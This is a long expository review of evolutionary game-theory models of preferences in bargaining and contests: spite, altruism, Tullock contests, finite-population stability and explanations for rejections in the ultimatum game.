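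In the 7–3 game the minmax payoff is 3, because a player who demands 3 gets at least that. Suppose that incumbents demand 7 half the time when they meet each other, and so average 3.75. They want outsiders to do as badly as possible, so they always demand 7 from them. Newcomers can then get no more than 3 from incumbents. They may earn 5 from each other, but they rarely meet while there are few of them. The wasteful population survives because its members are hostile to outsiders. By the same reasoning, a population can be stable if its members demand 7 from each other less than about 63% of the time, with average payoffs between 3 and 5.

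Incumbents in this game only need to know that an opponent isn't one of them, not exactly what type it is, because demanding 7 minimises any opponent's payoff.

Herold and Kuzmics also argue that preferences over outcomes alone are vulnerable to drift in every game where the highest possible payoff exceeds the efficient one, as 7 exceeds 5 in the 7–3 game. Suppose a population of guarded types is joined by people who behave exactly like them towards everyone present, but who would do whatever is best for a type that does not yet exist. The newcomers earn the same as guarded types, so they can gradually replace them by chance. If the favoured type then appears, it gets 7 in almost every meeting.

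People seem to care about more than outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment by Charness and Levine (2007) in which the firm chose part of a worker's wage and luck determined the rest. Workers reacted differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a low choice by the firm and good luck or a high choice and bad luck. This is evidence that people judge intentions, though it falls well short of showing the complete hostility to outsiders in the theorem. Incumbents need not be so hostile, since they only have to leave newcomers with less than they earn themselves.

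Herold and Kuzmics conclude that if incumbents can discriminate in this way and preferences are observable, the indirect approach predicts almost nothing about outcomes beyond the minmax condition. The case for efficiency thus depends on a restriction that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya placed on preferences, much as the case for stubbornness depended on the narrower restrictions they had criticised.

### Buyers and sellers

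So far, anyone in the population could meet anyone else, but buyers bargain with sellers, and employers with workers. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model to separate populations, each with its own role and possibly its own payoffs. A preference then spreads among buyers if those who hold it do better than other buyers, and likewise among sellers.

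Tu and Juang find that when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. With two populations, a Pareto-efficient outcome that is also a strict equilibrium is stable at any p.

Suppose every seller in the 7–3 game demands 7 and every buyer demands 3. They always agree and share the full 10, and the outcome is stable because this equilibrium is strict. The opposite arrangement, in which buyers demand 7 and sellers demand 3, is just as stable. Players can use their roles to coordinate on who gets the 7, which strangers in a single population could not do.

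If players can demand any whole number, 9 for sellers and 1 for buyers passes the test, as does 5 each. Selection for efficiency then eliminates failed bargains but not lopsided ones. A seller's stubbornness doesn't reduce the total as long as buyers always yield, and newcomers who want to replace a 9–1 split with an equal one can't make sellers better off. A single population tends towards equal splits partly because everyone in it is in the same position.

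If p is slightly below 1, Tu and Juang can guarantee only that a stable outcome in which each population takes a single action is weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make everyone strictly better off. Sellers could therefore keep losing money unnecessarily if the change that would help them left buyers no better off.

Stability is harder to achieve with three or more populations. Suppose buyers, sellers and brokers meet in threes, and a few newcomers enter two of these populations. Any joint departure from the usual behaviour may hurt one of the newcomers in a given meeting. But they can behave differently depending on who else is there, so that a newcomer who loses in one kind of meeting gains in another. Tu and Juang give examples in which newcomers break up Pareto-efficient strict equilibria in this way. They rule this out by requiring that whenever any group of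 players departs from the equilibrium, the group's total payoff falls.

### Choosing whom to bargain with

In Wang and Wu's model of partner choice, people can leave a partner for someone better. Partners can also coordinate on an agreement that neither wants to break. For example, two players in the 7–3 game might toss a coin to decide who demands 7. Neither would gain by ignoring the coin, and each averages 5, so they can share the full 10 fairly without both having to demand 3.

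Wang and Wu find that caring only about efficiency can be a disadvantage. Every agreement in the 7–3 game divides the full 10, so someone who cares only about the pair's total is as happy with 3 as with 7. An obstinate partner can therefore keep taking 7 indefinitely. Payoff maximisers would object to getting 3 if they could do better elsewhere, but they may end up in an equilibrium that wastes part of the total.

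Preferences that rank the two aims can avoid both problems. Wang and Wu's "morally constrained selfish" types want above all to play efficiently with their partner, and among efficient outcomes they prefer the one that gives them most. If types are visible, two such people who are each getting 3 from obstinate partners can leave them, find each other and toss a coin, which gives them as much on average as any rival type gets. They protect their 5 by being willing to leave, whereas guarded types under random matching did so by being willing to end up with nothing.

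The ranking matters because a person who adds up the two aims with fixed weights will give up some efficiency for a large enough personal gain, or the reverse. Wang and Wu show that for any such weights, there is a game in which this type of person does worse than a rival.

When types are hidden, leaving a partner becomes risky. Someone who gives up a sure 3 to toss a coin with a stranger may find that the stranger demands 7 whatever the coin shows. Morally constrained selfish types may therefore stay with partners who exploit them, and in many games they lose their advantage. Parochial efficient types, Wang and Wu's term for people who care about the pair's total only when matched with their own kind, keep their advantage because they have nothing to lose by leaving a partner of another type.

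## The case that selection favours spite

A stubborn player refuses a bad deal because of what it offers them, while a spiteful player also cares about what the other side gets and will give up some material payoff to lower it. There are two arguments that selection favours spiteful players. In one, visible spite acts as a commitment, like the overconfidence of the firms in Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's example. The other works even if preferences are hidden, but only if people compete for success with a small number of rivals.

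### Visible spite as a commitment

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied a game in which two players each choose a number. A player who chooses a while the other chooses b receives

a(κb + m − a),

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how one player's action affects the other. If κ is negative, each player's action hurts the other, as when two people fish in the same lake. If κ is positive, each player's action helps the other, as when partners work on a joint project. Players care about their own material payoff plus some multiple of the other player's. This multiple, the weight they put on the other player, is negative if they are spiteful.

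Bester and Güth considered helpful actions and found that altruism is stable. Bolle (2000), commenting on their article, and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to harmful actions, for which spite is stable. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Possajennikov showed that the only evolutionarily stable weight is κ/(2 − κ).

Suppose that κ is −1 and m is 1, so the stable weight is −1/3. Two payoff maximisers each choose 0.333. If one player is visibly spiteful, that player chooses 0.4 and the payoff maximiser cuts back to 0.3. Two spiteful players each choose 0.375. The payoffs to the player named in each row are:

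| | Meets a spiteful player | Meets a payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful player | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| Payoff maximiser | 0.090 | 0.111 |

A spiteful player does better than a payoff maximiser against either type of opponent, so spite takes over, and everyone's payoff falls from 0.111 to 0.094. When the first spiteful player raises their action from 0.333 to 0.4, the increase on its own lowers their payoff by about 0.004. The opponent then lowers their own action, which raises the spiteful player's payoff by about 0.013.

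The stable weight depends on how strongly opponents react. Suppose that an opponent changes b by s for each unit by which a player raises a. Somebody who took this reaction into account would choose a so that

κb + m − 2a + κsa = 0.

A player who takes b as given, but puts weight w on the opponent's payoff, chooses a so that

κb + m − 2a + wκb = 0.

The two choices are the same if wb = sa. When all players are alike, a = b, so w = s. An opponent who also has weight w reacts at the rate s = κ(1 + w)/2, which gives w = κ/(2 − κ). A player with this weight gets the benefit of influencing the opponent without having to think about that influence.

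When κ is positive, the same formula gives altruism. If κ is 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3, and two altruists earn 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 for two payoff maximisers. Each encourages the other to work harder, as with overconfidence in a joint project.

In this game κ determines both whether an action hurts the other player and how the other player reacts, but in other games the two can vary independently. DiGiovanni and colleagues point to later work in which the reaction partly determines whether altruism or spite survives. In an arms race, for example, a harmful action provokes more harm, so visible spite can bring retaliation and visible altruism can be the better commitment. Bargaining over a fixed sum favours spite more, because the other side usually backs down.

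The objections to other visible commitments apply here too. Two players who each chose 0.25 would earn 0.125 each, more than the 0.094 that spiteful players earn against each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's newcomers could therefore act like the spiteful players when they meet them and cooperate among themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that the spiteful preference is no longer uniquely stable once people can commit to a fixed action. A newcomer who always chooses 0.375 earns the same 0.094 against spiteful players, so selection does not remove the newcomer.

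If opponents cannot see that a player is spiteful, they keep choosing 0.333. The spiteful player then chooses 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 that payoff maximisers earn against one another.

### When there are few rivals

A spiteful player whose preferences are hidden still hurts the opponent, who earns only 0.093. In a small population, reducing the opponent's payoff can put the spiteful player ahead of the average, as it did for the vengeful responder in a group of 10.

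Suppose three people play the 7–3 game with one another and all demand 7, so they all earn 0. If one of them switches to demanding 3, that person earns 3 in each game. The other two each earn 7 against the person who gave way and 0 against each other, an average of 3.5. Giving way raises the others' payoffs by more than it raises that person's own, so selection works against it. A population of three can therefore remain stuck with everyone demanding 7 and earning nothing.

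Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, redefined evolutionary stability for populations like this one. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, explains the definition. The smallest possible group of newcomers is one person, so the test adds a single newcomer to a population in which everyone else uses the same strategy. That strategy is stable if the newcomer always earns less than the others do with the newcomer among them. In a population of N, the newcomer succeeds if

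(newcomer's payoff) − (sum of the others' payoffs)/(N − 1)

is positive. If a strategy is stable, a single player cannot raise this difference by departing from it. People who cared about their own payoff and put a weight of −1/(N − 1) on each rival's would settle on the same strategy. Selection on material success in a small population thus rewards people for behaving as if they wanted to beat the average.

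An act that costs the actor c and costs everybody else a total of H lowers the others' average by H/(N − 1). It therefore gives the actor a relative advantage if

H > (N − 1)c.

In the game with κ at −1, a hidden spiteful player loses about 0.003 in each meeting and reduces the opponent's payoff by six times as much. The spiteful player does better than the payoff maximisers if the population has fewer than seven members. This advantage doesn't require opponents to notice the spite or react to it.

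Biologists had already considered harm of this kind. According to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979), Hamilton expected spite to evolve only between individuals less closely related than average. Verner later suggested that animals may defend larger territories than would otherwise be best for them, because this denies limited resources to all other animals, related or not.

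A small population can also cancel the commitment value of altruism. With κ at 0.5, an altruist whose preferences are observable earns 0.446 against a payoff maximiser, slightly more than the 0.444 that payoff maximisers earn from each other. But the payoff maximiser earns 0.465. If everybody meets everybody else once, a lone altruist therefore earns less than the others in any population of 12 or fewer. When actions are harmful, by contrast, observability and small populations both favour spite.

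### Contests for a prize

In a simple Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, people spend effort to win a prize, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Suppose that the prize is 100 and that the five contestants are the whole population. If x is the effort of each of N payoff maximisers and V is the prize,

x = V(N − 1)/N².

Here that is 16 each. Everyone wins 20 on average and keeps 4.

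If one of the five now spends 20, that person's average payoff falls from 4 to 3.8, but everybody else's falls further, to 3.0, so the big spender moves ahead of the others. The population settles when everybody spends 20, which uses up the whole prize. Anybody who then cut back to 16 would earn 0.7, less than the 0.8 the others would earn.

If total effort is X, each unit of effort brings in 100/X on average and costs 1. Each unit therefore makes a profit as long as X is below 100, so whoever spends most earns most. If X is above 100, whoever spends most loses most. This is true however many people spend more or less than the rest, so two or three people who agreed to hold back would still earn less than the others when X is below 100.

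Leininger (2009), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, applied the indirect approach to contests, so that selection acts on preferences instead of efforts. Suppose five contestants compete for a prize of 100, and each puts a weight of −1/4 on every rival's payoff. Each gains 100 by winning and feels a loss of 25 if a rival wins, so each spends 20, as a payoff maximiser would for a prize of 125. In general, N such contestants behave as if the prize were worth N/(N − 1) times its true value. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their efforts whether they wanted to hurt their rivals or overvalued winning.

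Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that contestants may together spend even more than the prize is worth. This happens when there are increasing returns to effort, meaning that a contestant who doubles their effort more than doubles their odds against a given rival. In the model, a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to their effort raised to the power r. With N contestants and a prize worth V, the stable effort is rV/N each, so the total is rV however many contestants there are. If r is 1.2, five payoff maximisers spend 19.2 each for a prize of 100, while five contestants in a stable population spend 24 each and lose 4 each on average.

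Any of them could earn 0 by staying out. But the remaining four would then each win 25 on average and spend 24, which would put them 1 ahead of the person who stayed out. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, finds the imitation behind this result implausible because it can violate individual rationality. This objection is strongest if people choose whom to copy and can see that they would be better off not competing. It is weaker if success means offspring, since animals that inherit a disposition to compete don't make that comparison.

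Leininger (2019) does not think contestants in nature are overspending. If one animal takes a resource, the others lose the chance to use it, so the winner gains 100 and each of the four losers is 25 worse off. Winning is therefore worth 125 more than losing, which exceeds the total effort of 120. This argument suits a contest over something the contestants would otherwise share, or a tariff that transfers money from the losing groups to the winner. It is less convincing if the prize comes from outside, because then the contestants would have been richer if nobody had competed. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that overspending can occur even without increasing returns if contestants choose how likely they are to take part.

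The two arguments for spite give very different results in a two-person Tullock contest. When two payoff maximisers compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25. If one visibly raises its effort to 26, the other's best reply is 24.99. Because the rival hardly reduces its effort, a little visible spite has almost no commitment effect. But if the two are the whole population, the weight on the rival's payoff is −1, and each spends 50 and earns 0 instead of 25. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove more generally that two contestants can only lose from mutual spite and can only gain from mutual altruism.

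### Envy that depends on altruists

Konrad, in *Altruism and Envy in Contests* (working paper 2002, journal version 2004), showed that envy can survive in a very large population with hidden preferences. In his model, people meet in pairs, and whoever makes the greater effort wins the prize for certain. Some people are altruists, who gain satisfaction worth a fraction α of the prize's value if their opponent wins. The rest are envious and suffer a loss of β times the prize's value if their opponent wins.

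Suppose the prize is 100 and α and β are both 0.5. Winning rather than losing is then worth 50 to an altruist and 150 to an envious person. People have to vary their effort unpredictably, because an opponent could narrowly beat any effort known in advance. If half the population is altruistic, altruists spend between 0 and 25, and envious people spend between 25 and 100. An altruist wins a quarter of the time and spends 12.5 on average, while an envious person wins three quarters of the time and spends 62.5 on average. After subtracting what they spend, both types therefore earn 12.5 on average. Payoff maximisers who met only each other would earn 0 on average, because their combined spending would on average equal the prize.

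Konrad calls this a symbiosis. Envious people do well among altruists, who leave them much of the prize. When most people are envious, altruists do better than envious people because they waste less effort. If these are the only two types, the population settles with a share of β/(α + β) altruists, which rises as envy gets stronger.

A payoff maximiser would do better than either type. In the population that is half altruistic, a payoff maximiser who spent 25 would beat every altruist and earn 25 on average. Konrad acknowledges that payoff maximisers could invade any such mixture and would take over. His result therefore explains how envy can persist beside altruism only if something keeps out people who feel neither. It doesn't overturn the case against hidden preferences in large populations.

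### Refusing offers and rejecting peace

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of s from a sum of 10 loses s and costs the proposer 10 − s. By the condition for harmful acts, refusing gives a relative advantage if 10 − s is more than (N − 1)s, or equivalently if s is less than 10/N. In a population of five, responders should refuse anything below 2. With Huck and Oechssler's sum of 2 and offer of 0.1, the same calculation gives their limit of 20 people.

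Konrad and Morath (2016), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, studied take-it-or-leave-it offers in finite populations where one side may know something the other doesn't. They found that responders refuse some offers that are better than what they would get without a deal. Proposers may offer more than payoff maximisers would, but trade still fails more often.

Suppose that the sum is again 10 and that without a deal the responder gets 1 and the proposer gets 2. A deal then creates a gain of 7 for the two together. Refusing s costs the responder s − 1 and the proposer 8 − s, so a responder in a population of N refuses anything below

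1 + 7/N.

In a population of five this is 2.4. The responder insists on the outside option plus a fifth of the joint gain. A proposer who knows this can offer 2.4 without losing the deal.

Agreement is harder if the responder cannot tell how much the proposer stands to gain. Suppose neither side has an outside option and only the proposer knows whether the sum is 1 or 19. In a population of five, a responder who knew the sum would accept 0.2 out of 1 but insist on 3.8 out of 19. If responders accepted every offer of 0.2, proposers with 19 would offer 0.2 too. In one equilibrium, responders refuse 24% of offers of 0.2, which is just enough to make proposers with 19 offer 3.8. Some deals over the smaller sum therefore fail, although payoff-maximising responders would accept them all. Konrad and Morath likewise find that trade can break down even when the responder has no private information.

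In the working-paper version, Konrad and Morath (2014) attribute these results to a concern with relative material payoff. They also point out that a wish to punish selfish proposers, or favouritism towards one's own group, would produce the same behaviour. A refusal in the laboratory is therefore compatible with spite but doesn't distinguish it from these other motives.

*Evolutionary determinants of war* applies the same reasoning to disputes between states. Players meet in pairs and can accept a given division of a territory or fight over it in a Tullock contest. Suppose the territory is worth 10 and the sides are equally strong. Payoff maximisers would each spend 2.5 on a war and keep 2.5 on average, so they accept any share of at least 2.5. In a population of four, evolutionarily stable players refuse anything below 3.33, although a war would leave them with only 1.67 on average. In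 a population of two, they refuse anything below 5, although a war would leave them with nothing on average. Selection favours refusing because the rival would end up with nothing too.

Differences in strength change the divisions that both sides will accept. Suppose the population is four and one side would win two thirds of wars in which both made the same effort. If that side maximised its payoff, it would need only 4.44, so it would accept an equal split. The stable strategy is to refuse anything below 5.19, which rules out an equal split. This describes real states only if governments copy the decision rules of governments that did better, as Konrad and Morath suppose.

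### How fast spite fades

For games in which people meet in pairs, the effect of population size is:

| Population | Weight on each rival | Demands for 7 in the 7–3 game | Average payoff in the 7–3 game | Smallest acceptable share of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 100% | 0 | 5.00 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 100% | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 67% | 2.8 | 2.00 |
| 11 | −0.1 | 49% | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 101 | −0.01 | 41% | 4.2 | 0.10 |

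The weight never reaches zero in a finite population, but its effect soon becomes too small to matter as the population grows. In a population of 101, responders accept 1% of the sum. Korth reports that people typically reject offers below 20%, which would match a population of five.

Spite fades because the person who gives something up to harm a rival shares the benefit with bystanders. If a responder ruins a proposer's deal, everyone who had no part in it also moves ahead of the proposer, without giving anything up. For the same reason, the number of people in a contest matters less than the number they are compared with in selection. If the five contestants for a prize of 100 came from a population of 100, the stable effort would be 16.2 each instead of 20.

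A large population can still favour spite if competition is local. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard model of selection rules out spite because it compares each type's payoff with that of the whole population. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes, so spite can evolve. In the contest, if people copied only the best performer in their own group of five, the stable effort would again be 20, even in a population of a million.

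Competition may also be only partly local. Suppose that a fraction λ of the comparisons that decide a responder's success are with the proposer in the same bargain, and that the rest are with a very large population. The responder then puts a weight of −λ on the proposer's payoff and refuses any share of 10 below

10λ/(1 + λ).

This is 5 if all comparisons are with the proposer, 2 if a quarter are, and 0.91 if a tenth are. Making a quarter of comparisons local therefore has the same effect as a total population of five.

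Two employees competing for one promotion are in this position, as are artificial agents whose training rewards their rank among a few rivals. A seller in a large market is not, because ruining one competitor mostly benefits the others. Comparisons between groups also work against spite. Five people who each spend 20 on a contest for 100 earn nothing, while five who each spend 16 earn 4 apiece. If people also copy members of richer groups, or if richer groups grow faster, restraint can spread even though the biggest spender in each group earns more than its other members.

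## Why people reject unfair offers

A responder who refuses a low offer immediately gives up money. Selection could still favour the disposition to refuse, either because it brings better offers or because refusing costs a rival more than it costs the responder. Refusing may also never have been an advantage, and may survive only because it does so little harm that selection is slow to remove it. Economists have run ultimatum experiments for more than forty years, and the results help to rule out some of these explanations.

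### What people do in the laboratory

The figures that Huck and Oechssler cite, such as the 43% of proposers who offered an equal split, come from Harrison and McCabe (1992), who pooled three earlier studies. Larger compilations give similar results. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarise several meta-analyses in which the average offer is 41.5% of the sum and the average minimum acceptable offer is 27.1%. Responders reject 16% of all offers. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are for a tenth of the sum or less. The rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very high at the lowest offers to low at half.

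When responders refuse low offers, even a proposer who cares only about money can do best by offering half. Suppose the sum is 10, everybody refuses 0, nobody refuses 5, and the refusal rate falls evenly in between. An offer of 5 then earns the proposer 5. An offer of 4 succeeds 80% of the time and earns 4.8 on average, and an offer of 2 succeeds 40% of the time and earns 3.2.

Schank and Miller find it puzzling that the average offer is so far above the average minimal acceptable offer, because a stingier proposer could apparently exploit the gap. But responders have different minimums, so lower offers are rejected more often. In the example, an offer of 2.5, the average minimal acceptable offer, is rejected half the time and earns the proposer only 3.75 on average. It is harder to explain why responders reject low offers at all.

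Experimenters measure refusals in two ways. In the direct-response method, the responder sees an offer and answers it. In the strategy method, the responder states in advance which offers they would accept. This reveals their minimal acceptable offer even if the proposer doesn't make a low offer.

### Refusal as an advantage in small groups

Huck and Oechssler show that vengeful types whose preferences are hidden do better than payoff maximisers when the group is smaller than a certain size. This limit can be derived by counting refused offers. Suppose that each member of a group of N plays every other member once in each role, and that everyone offers ε out of 2 because there are still too few vengeful members to deter low offers.

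As a responder, a vengeful member gives up ε in each of N − 1 games. As a proposer, however, the same person meets one vengeful responder fewer than a payoff maximiser does, because nobody plays against themselves. The vengeful member therefore has one more offer accepted, which is worth 2 − ε. Vengeful members earn more than payoff maximisers if

2 − ε > (N − 1)ε, which gives N < 2/ε.

When ε is 0.1, the limit is 20 members. In a group of 10, vengeful types spread until there are six. At most four of the other nine members would then accept an offer of 0.1, and a proposer who made it would earn at most 0.84 on average, so everybody offers 1. With no low offers to refuse, both types earn the same and selection stops, though the other four members may still accept any offer. In groups of 20 or more, the outcome depends on the starting mix: vengeful types persist if they are common enough to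 deter low offers from the beginning, and die out if they are rare.

Few people live in a closed population of fewer than 20, so Huck and Oechssler also consider a population of any size divided into separate groups. People play only within their own group, a group splits when it reaches a maximum size, and rare mutations change somebody's type or move them elsewhere. Huck and Oechssler prove that if the maximum size is below 2/ε, then as mutations become extremely rare, people almost always make fair offers in the long run, whatever the starting point. A single vengeful mutant can turn a selfish group into a fair one, while the reverse takes at least two mutations. If groups can be larger, fair groups and selfish groups may both exist in the long run.

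The theorem does not show how quickly people start making fair offers. Types compete across the whole population, and members of a wholly selfish group average a payoff of 1 per game. Until fair offers become established, everyone in a group with one vengeful member averages less than that and so does worse than people in other groups. The limit on group size is also strict when the low offer is about the size that people refuse in experiments. If it is a fifth of the sum, groups must have fewer than five members.

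### Refusal as a cheap mistake

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) explains why responders refuse low offers without assuming that refusing gives them any advantage. Suppose the sum is 40 and a responder refuses an offer of 1. The responder loses 1, but the proposer loses 31 if an offer of 9 would have been accepted. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to learn which offers will be accepted, while responders have little reason to learn to accept low ones.

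In the model, proposers and responders belong to two large populations that adjust by trial and error. A proposer's strategy is an offer between 1 and 40, and a responder's is a minimal acceptable offer in the same range. Let y be the share of responders with a particular minimal acceptable offer, π their average payoff and π̄ the average payoff of all responders. Then y changes at the rate

(1 − δ)y(π − π̄) + δ(1/40 − y).

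The first part is selection, which increases y if these responders earn more than average. The second part is noise, which arises because a fraction δ of responders mistake the game for another and pick one of the 40 strategies at random. Proposers follow an equation of the same form, with their own δ.

If nearly all proposers offer 9, a responder whose minimal acceptable offer is 1 earns almost the same as one whose minimum is 9, because their earnings differ only when a proposer offers less by mistake, which is rare. Noise can therefore keep many responders' minimums high. For 9 to remain the best offer, about a fifth of responders must refuse 1, and about 3% must refuse 8.

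The second requirement looks hard to meet. In *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, van Schoor (2025) points out that noise pulls each strategy's share towards 1/40, or 2.5%, below the 3% needed. He explains that responders who insist on more than 9 earn almost nothing, so while noise keeps pushing people into those strategies, selection keeps moving them back into strategies that accept 9, including the one that rejects anything lower.

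Gale and colleagues computed how the populations evolved, starting with every strategy equally common. Proposers ended up offering 7 when both sides were equally noisy, 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, and 1 when proposers were a hundred times as noisy as responders.

Gale and colleagues expect responders to be the noisier side, because people pay less attention when they have less at stake. To represent this, they set each side's noise at

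αβ/(α + Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the best and the worst average payoff open to that side, and α and β are constants. When proposers offer 9, Δ is about 31 for proposers and 9 for responders. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, noise is 0.3% among proposers and 1% among responders. Proposers ended up offering 9 in all 16 combinations of α and β that Gale and colleagues tried from this starting point.

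They ask readers not to rely on the exact figure, because different assumptions about noise give different offers. Offers also depend on the starting point, since proposers end up offering 1 if all responders begin by accepting 1. The model can therefore explain how a willingness to refuse persists, but not how it arises.

It also produces almost no refusals once behaviour has settled, whereas laboratory responders reject 16% of offers. Gale and colleagues attribute these laboratory refusals to norms that people bring from everyday bargaining, where turning down an offer may protect a reputation or mean that a customer will look elsewhere. Because everyday bargaining seldom gives one side as much power as the proposer has in the ultimatum game, they expect these norms to give responders more than 20%. On this account, refusing may well be advantageous in everyday bargaining, and subjects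 are slow to stop doing it in the laboratory because the mistake loses them little money.

Van Schoor doubts that the model can also explain where the norms came from. He rebuilt it with individuals who imitate successful people around them, and found that the result may hold only if responders make unreasonably many more errors than proposers. It also requires populations large enough for chance events to cancel out. In finite populations, random shocks can destroy the equilibrium in which proposers offer 9.

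### Weak selection and random mutation

Rand and colleagues (2013) also have mutation supply the refusals, but in their model selection can be too weak to remove them. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) describe the model in an earlier paper that is also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. Each of 100 individuals has an offer and a minimal acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1 as shares of the sum, and plays everybody else in both roles. One individual at a time dies at random, and another reproduces with a probability proportional to

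exp(wπ),

where π is the individual's average payoff and w is the intensity of selection. If w is 1, somebody with a payoff of 1 is 2.7 times as likely to reproduce as somebody with a payoff of 0. If w is 0.001, the advantage is only 0.1%, so reproduction is almost entirely a matter of luck.

Offspring usually inherit their parent's strategy, but a mutant gets a new offer and a new minimal acceptable offer, each drawn at random from the whole range. When selection is strong, the average offer and the average minimal acceptable offer both stay near 0. As selection weakens, they rise towards 0.5 and at some point match the averages found in laboratory experiments.

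### Refusal as a way to get better offers

In a simulation by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), each proposer has a default offer but will offer less to a responder known to have accepted less. Refusing a low offer still loses the responder money, but accepting it can lead to more low offers.

A made-up example illustrates how little information this may take. Proposers divide 10. Those who know a responder's minimal acceptable offer propose exactly that amount, while the others offer 4 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. One responder accepts anything from 2 upwards, and another insists on 4. If s is the probability that the proposer knows, the accommodating responder averages

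2s + 3.8(1 − s),

and the insistent one averages

4s + 3.6(1 − s).

The insistent responder does better if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. This is the commitment effect Frank described, except that a record of past behaviour, rather than visible anger, reveals the responder's commitment.

Akdeniz and van Veelen built a more general version of the original model, in which a proposer knows the responder's minimal acceptable offer with a fixed probability, however the proposer learned it. Proposers can also evolve to raise an offer for a demanding responder, which the original model did not allow. As the probability rises from 0, responders become more demanding. Even proposers who don't know a responder's minimum evolve to offer more, because many responders would refuse a low offer. Until the probability passes about 0.7, the average offer from these uninformed proposers stays above the average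 minimal acceptable offer, as it does in experiments.

### What the minimal acceptable offers reveal

Akdeniz and van Veelen object that the results in the models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues come mainly from biased mutation. Suppose the average minimal acceptable offer is 0.1. If mutants draw a new value uniformly between 0 and 1, 90% of them get a higher one. Mutation then raises the average while selection lowers it, and the outcome depends largely on the range from which mutants draw.

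They call this global mutation and replace it with local mutation, in which a value moves up or down by a limited amount. In their version of Rand and colleagues' model, the limit is 0.1, so a mutant whose parent has a value of 0.1 is as likely to demand less as to demand more. Average offers and minimal acceptable offers then fall considerably, and selection must be much weaker to raise them to the levels seen in the laboratory. In Gale and colleagues' model, mutation must be much more frequent to do so.

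The effect that remains after this change arises mostly because some mistakes cost more than others. Proposers offer more than the average minimal acceptable offer because losing a deal would cost them more than the extra amount does. Responders gain little by becoming less demanding when most offers are already above their minimum. The result is a gap between offers and minimal acceptable offers, as in the experiments, though both are low here.

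When selection is weak enough for the simulation to match the laboratory averages, it fails to match real behaviour in other ways. With w at 0.001 and rare mutation, almost everyone in the simulated population behaves alike at any given time, but their shared behaviour drifts over the whole range. In real populations, individuals vary much more, and average behaviour differs much less between populations than it does over time in the simulation. Simulated offers and minimal acceptable offers also drift almost independently, so the average offer is below the average minimal acceptable offer nearly half the time. But in cross-cultural experiments, a society's offers are related to what its responders will accept.

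We can learn little from the averages themselves, because behaviour averages 0.5 without any selection, and a modeller can obtain any average between 0 and 0.5 by choosing how much to weaken selection. Schank and Miller also object that selection is unlikely to be weak on something as important to survival as the division of resources.

Akdeniz and van Veelen's main test uses the whole distribution of minimal acceptable offers. If refusing an offer never brings a benefit, selection always favours a lower minimum over a higher one. Mutation can keep higher values in the population, but it should not make them more common than lower ones. The most common minimal acceptable offer should therefore be 0, and each higher value should be rarer than the one before. Both models predict this, with global or local mutation.

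However, Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that used the strategy method and found that more responders had a minimal acceptable offer between 25% and 50% of the sum than below 25%.

They also tested whether subjects might simply be selfish people who make mistakes. One standard model of such mistakes makes the probability of accepting a share x

1/(1 + exp(−λx)),

where λ measures how reliably people choose what pays more. A responder who gets nothing either way accepts half the time, and any positive offer should succeed more often than it fails. The 11 studies that used the direct-response method contradict this. Responders accepted offers of 0 significantly less than half the time, and there was a range of low positive offers that they refused more often than they accepted. Subjects therefore seem to want to refuse such offers.

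The test counts against every model in which refusing is only ever a disadvantage and errors have no particular direction. The second condition matters for Gale and colleagues. If people learned to insist on a third or a half in other kinds of bargaining and brought that habit with them, their errors would not be random, and a peak well above 0 could appear for a time. But the habit would then explain the peak, and the small losses from mistakes would explain only why the peak disappears slowly.

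### What the comparison leaves standing

Commitment passes this test because it explains why selection would favour higher minimal acceptable offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen also prefer it because it applies to other games, including ones where both players lose the same amount from mistakes. They cite evidence that people can predict a stranger's refusals with some success, which would make commitment possible even without a reputation.

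Akdeniz and van Veelen argue for commitment largely because the alternatives they examined fail. They assume a probability that proposers recognise a demanding responder instead of deriving it from selection. Like other models of visible commitment, theirs has nothing to stop demands from rising above half. They believe that real demands stay at or below half because proposers can commit more easily than responders, but they do not model this.

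The test doesn't rule out the small-group explanation either. In Huck and Oechssler's model, refusing brings a relative advantage, so selection favours higher minimum acceptable offers up to a point. But selection would produce the laboratory average of 27% only if the population were about four people, or if more than a third of the comparisons that determine success were with the proposer in the same bargain.

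Schank and Miller offer another explanation that does not require anybody to recognise a demanding responder. Their simulated people live in groups and accumulate resources by playing the ultimatum game. To reproduce, they need a certain amount of resources and a minimum interval between births. Suppose that the average sum to be divided is 10 and the minimum interval is 150 games. A birth then requires 750 units, which somebody earning 5 a game accumulates in 150 games. Somebody earning 6 has enough after 125 games but still has to wait until the 150th, while somebody earning 4 has to wait until the 188th. Earning more than 5 therefore doesn't bring the next birth any closer, although any surplus counts towards the one after.

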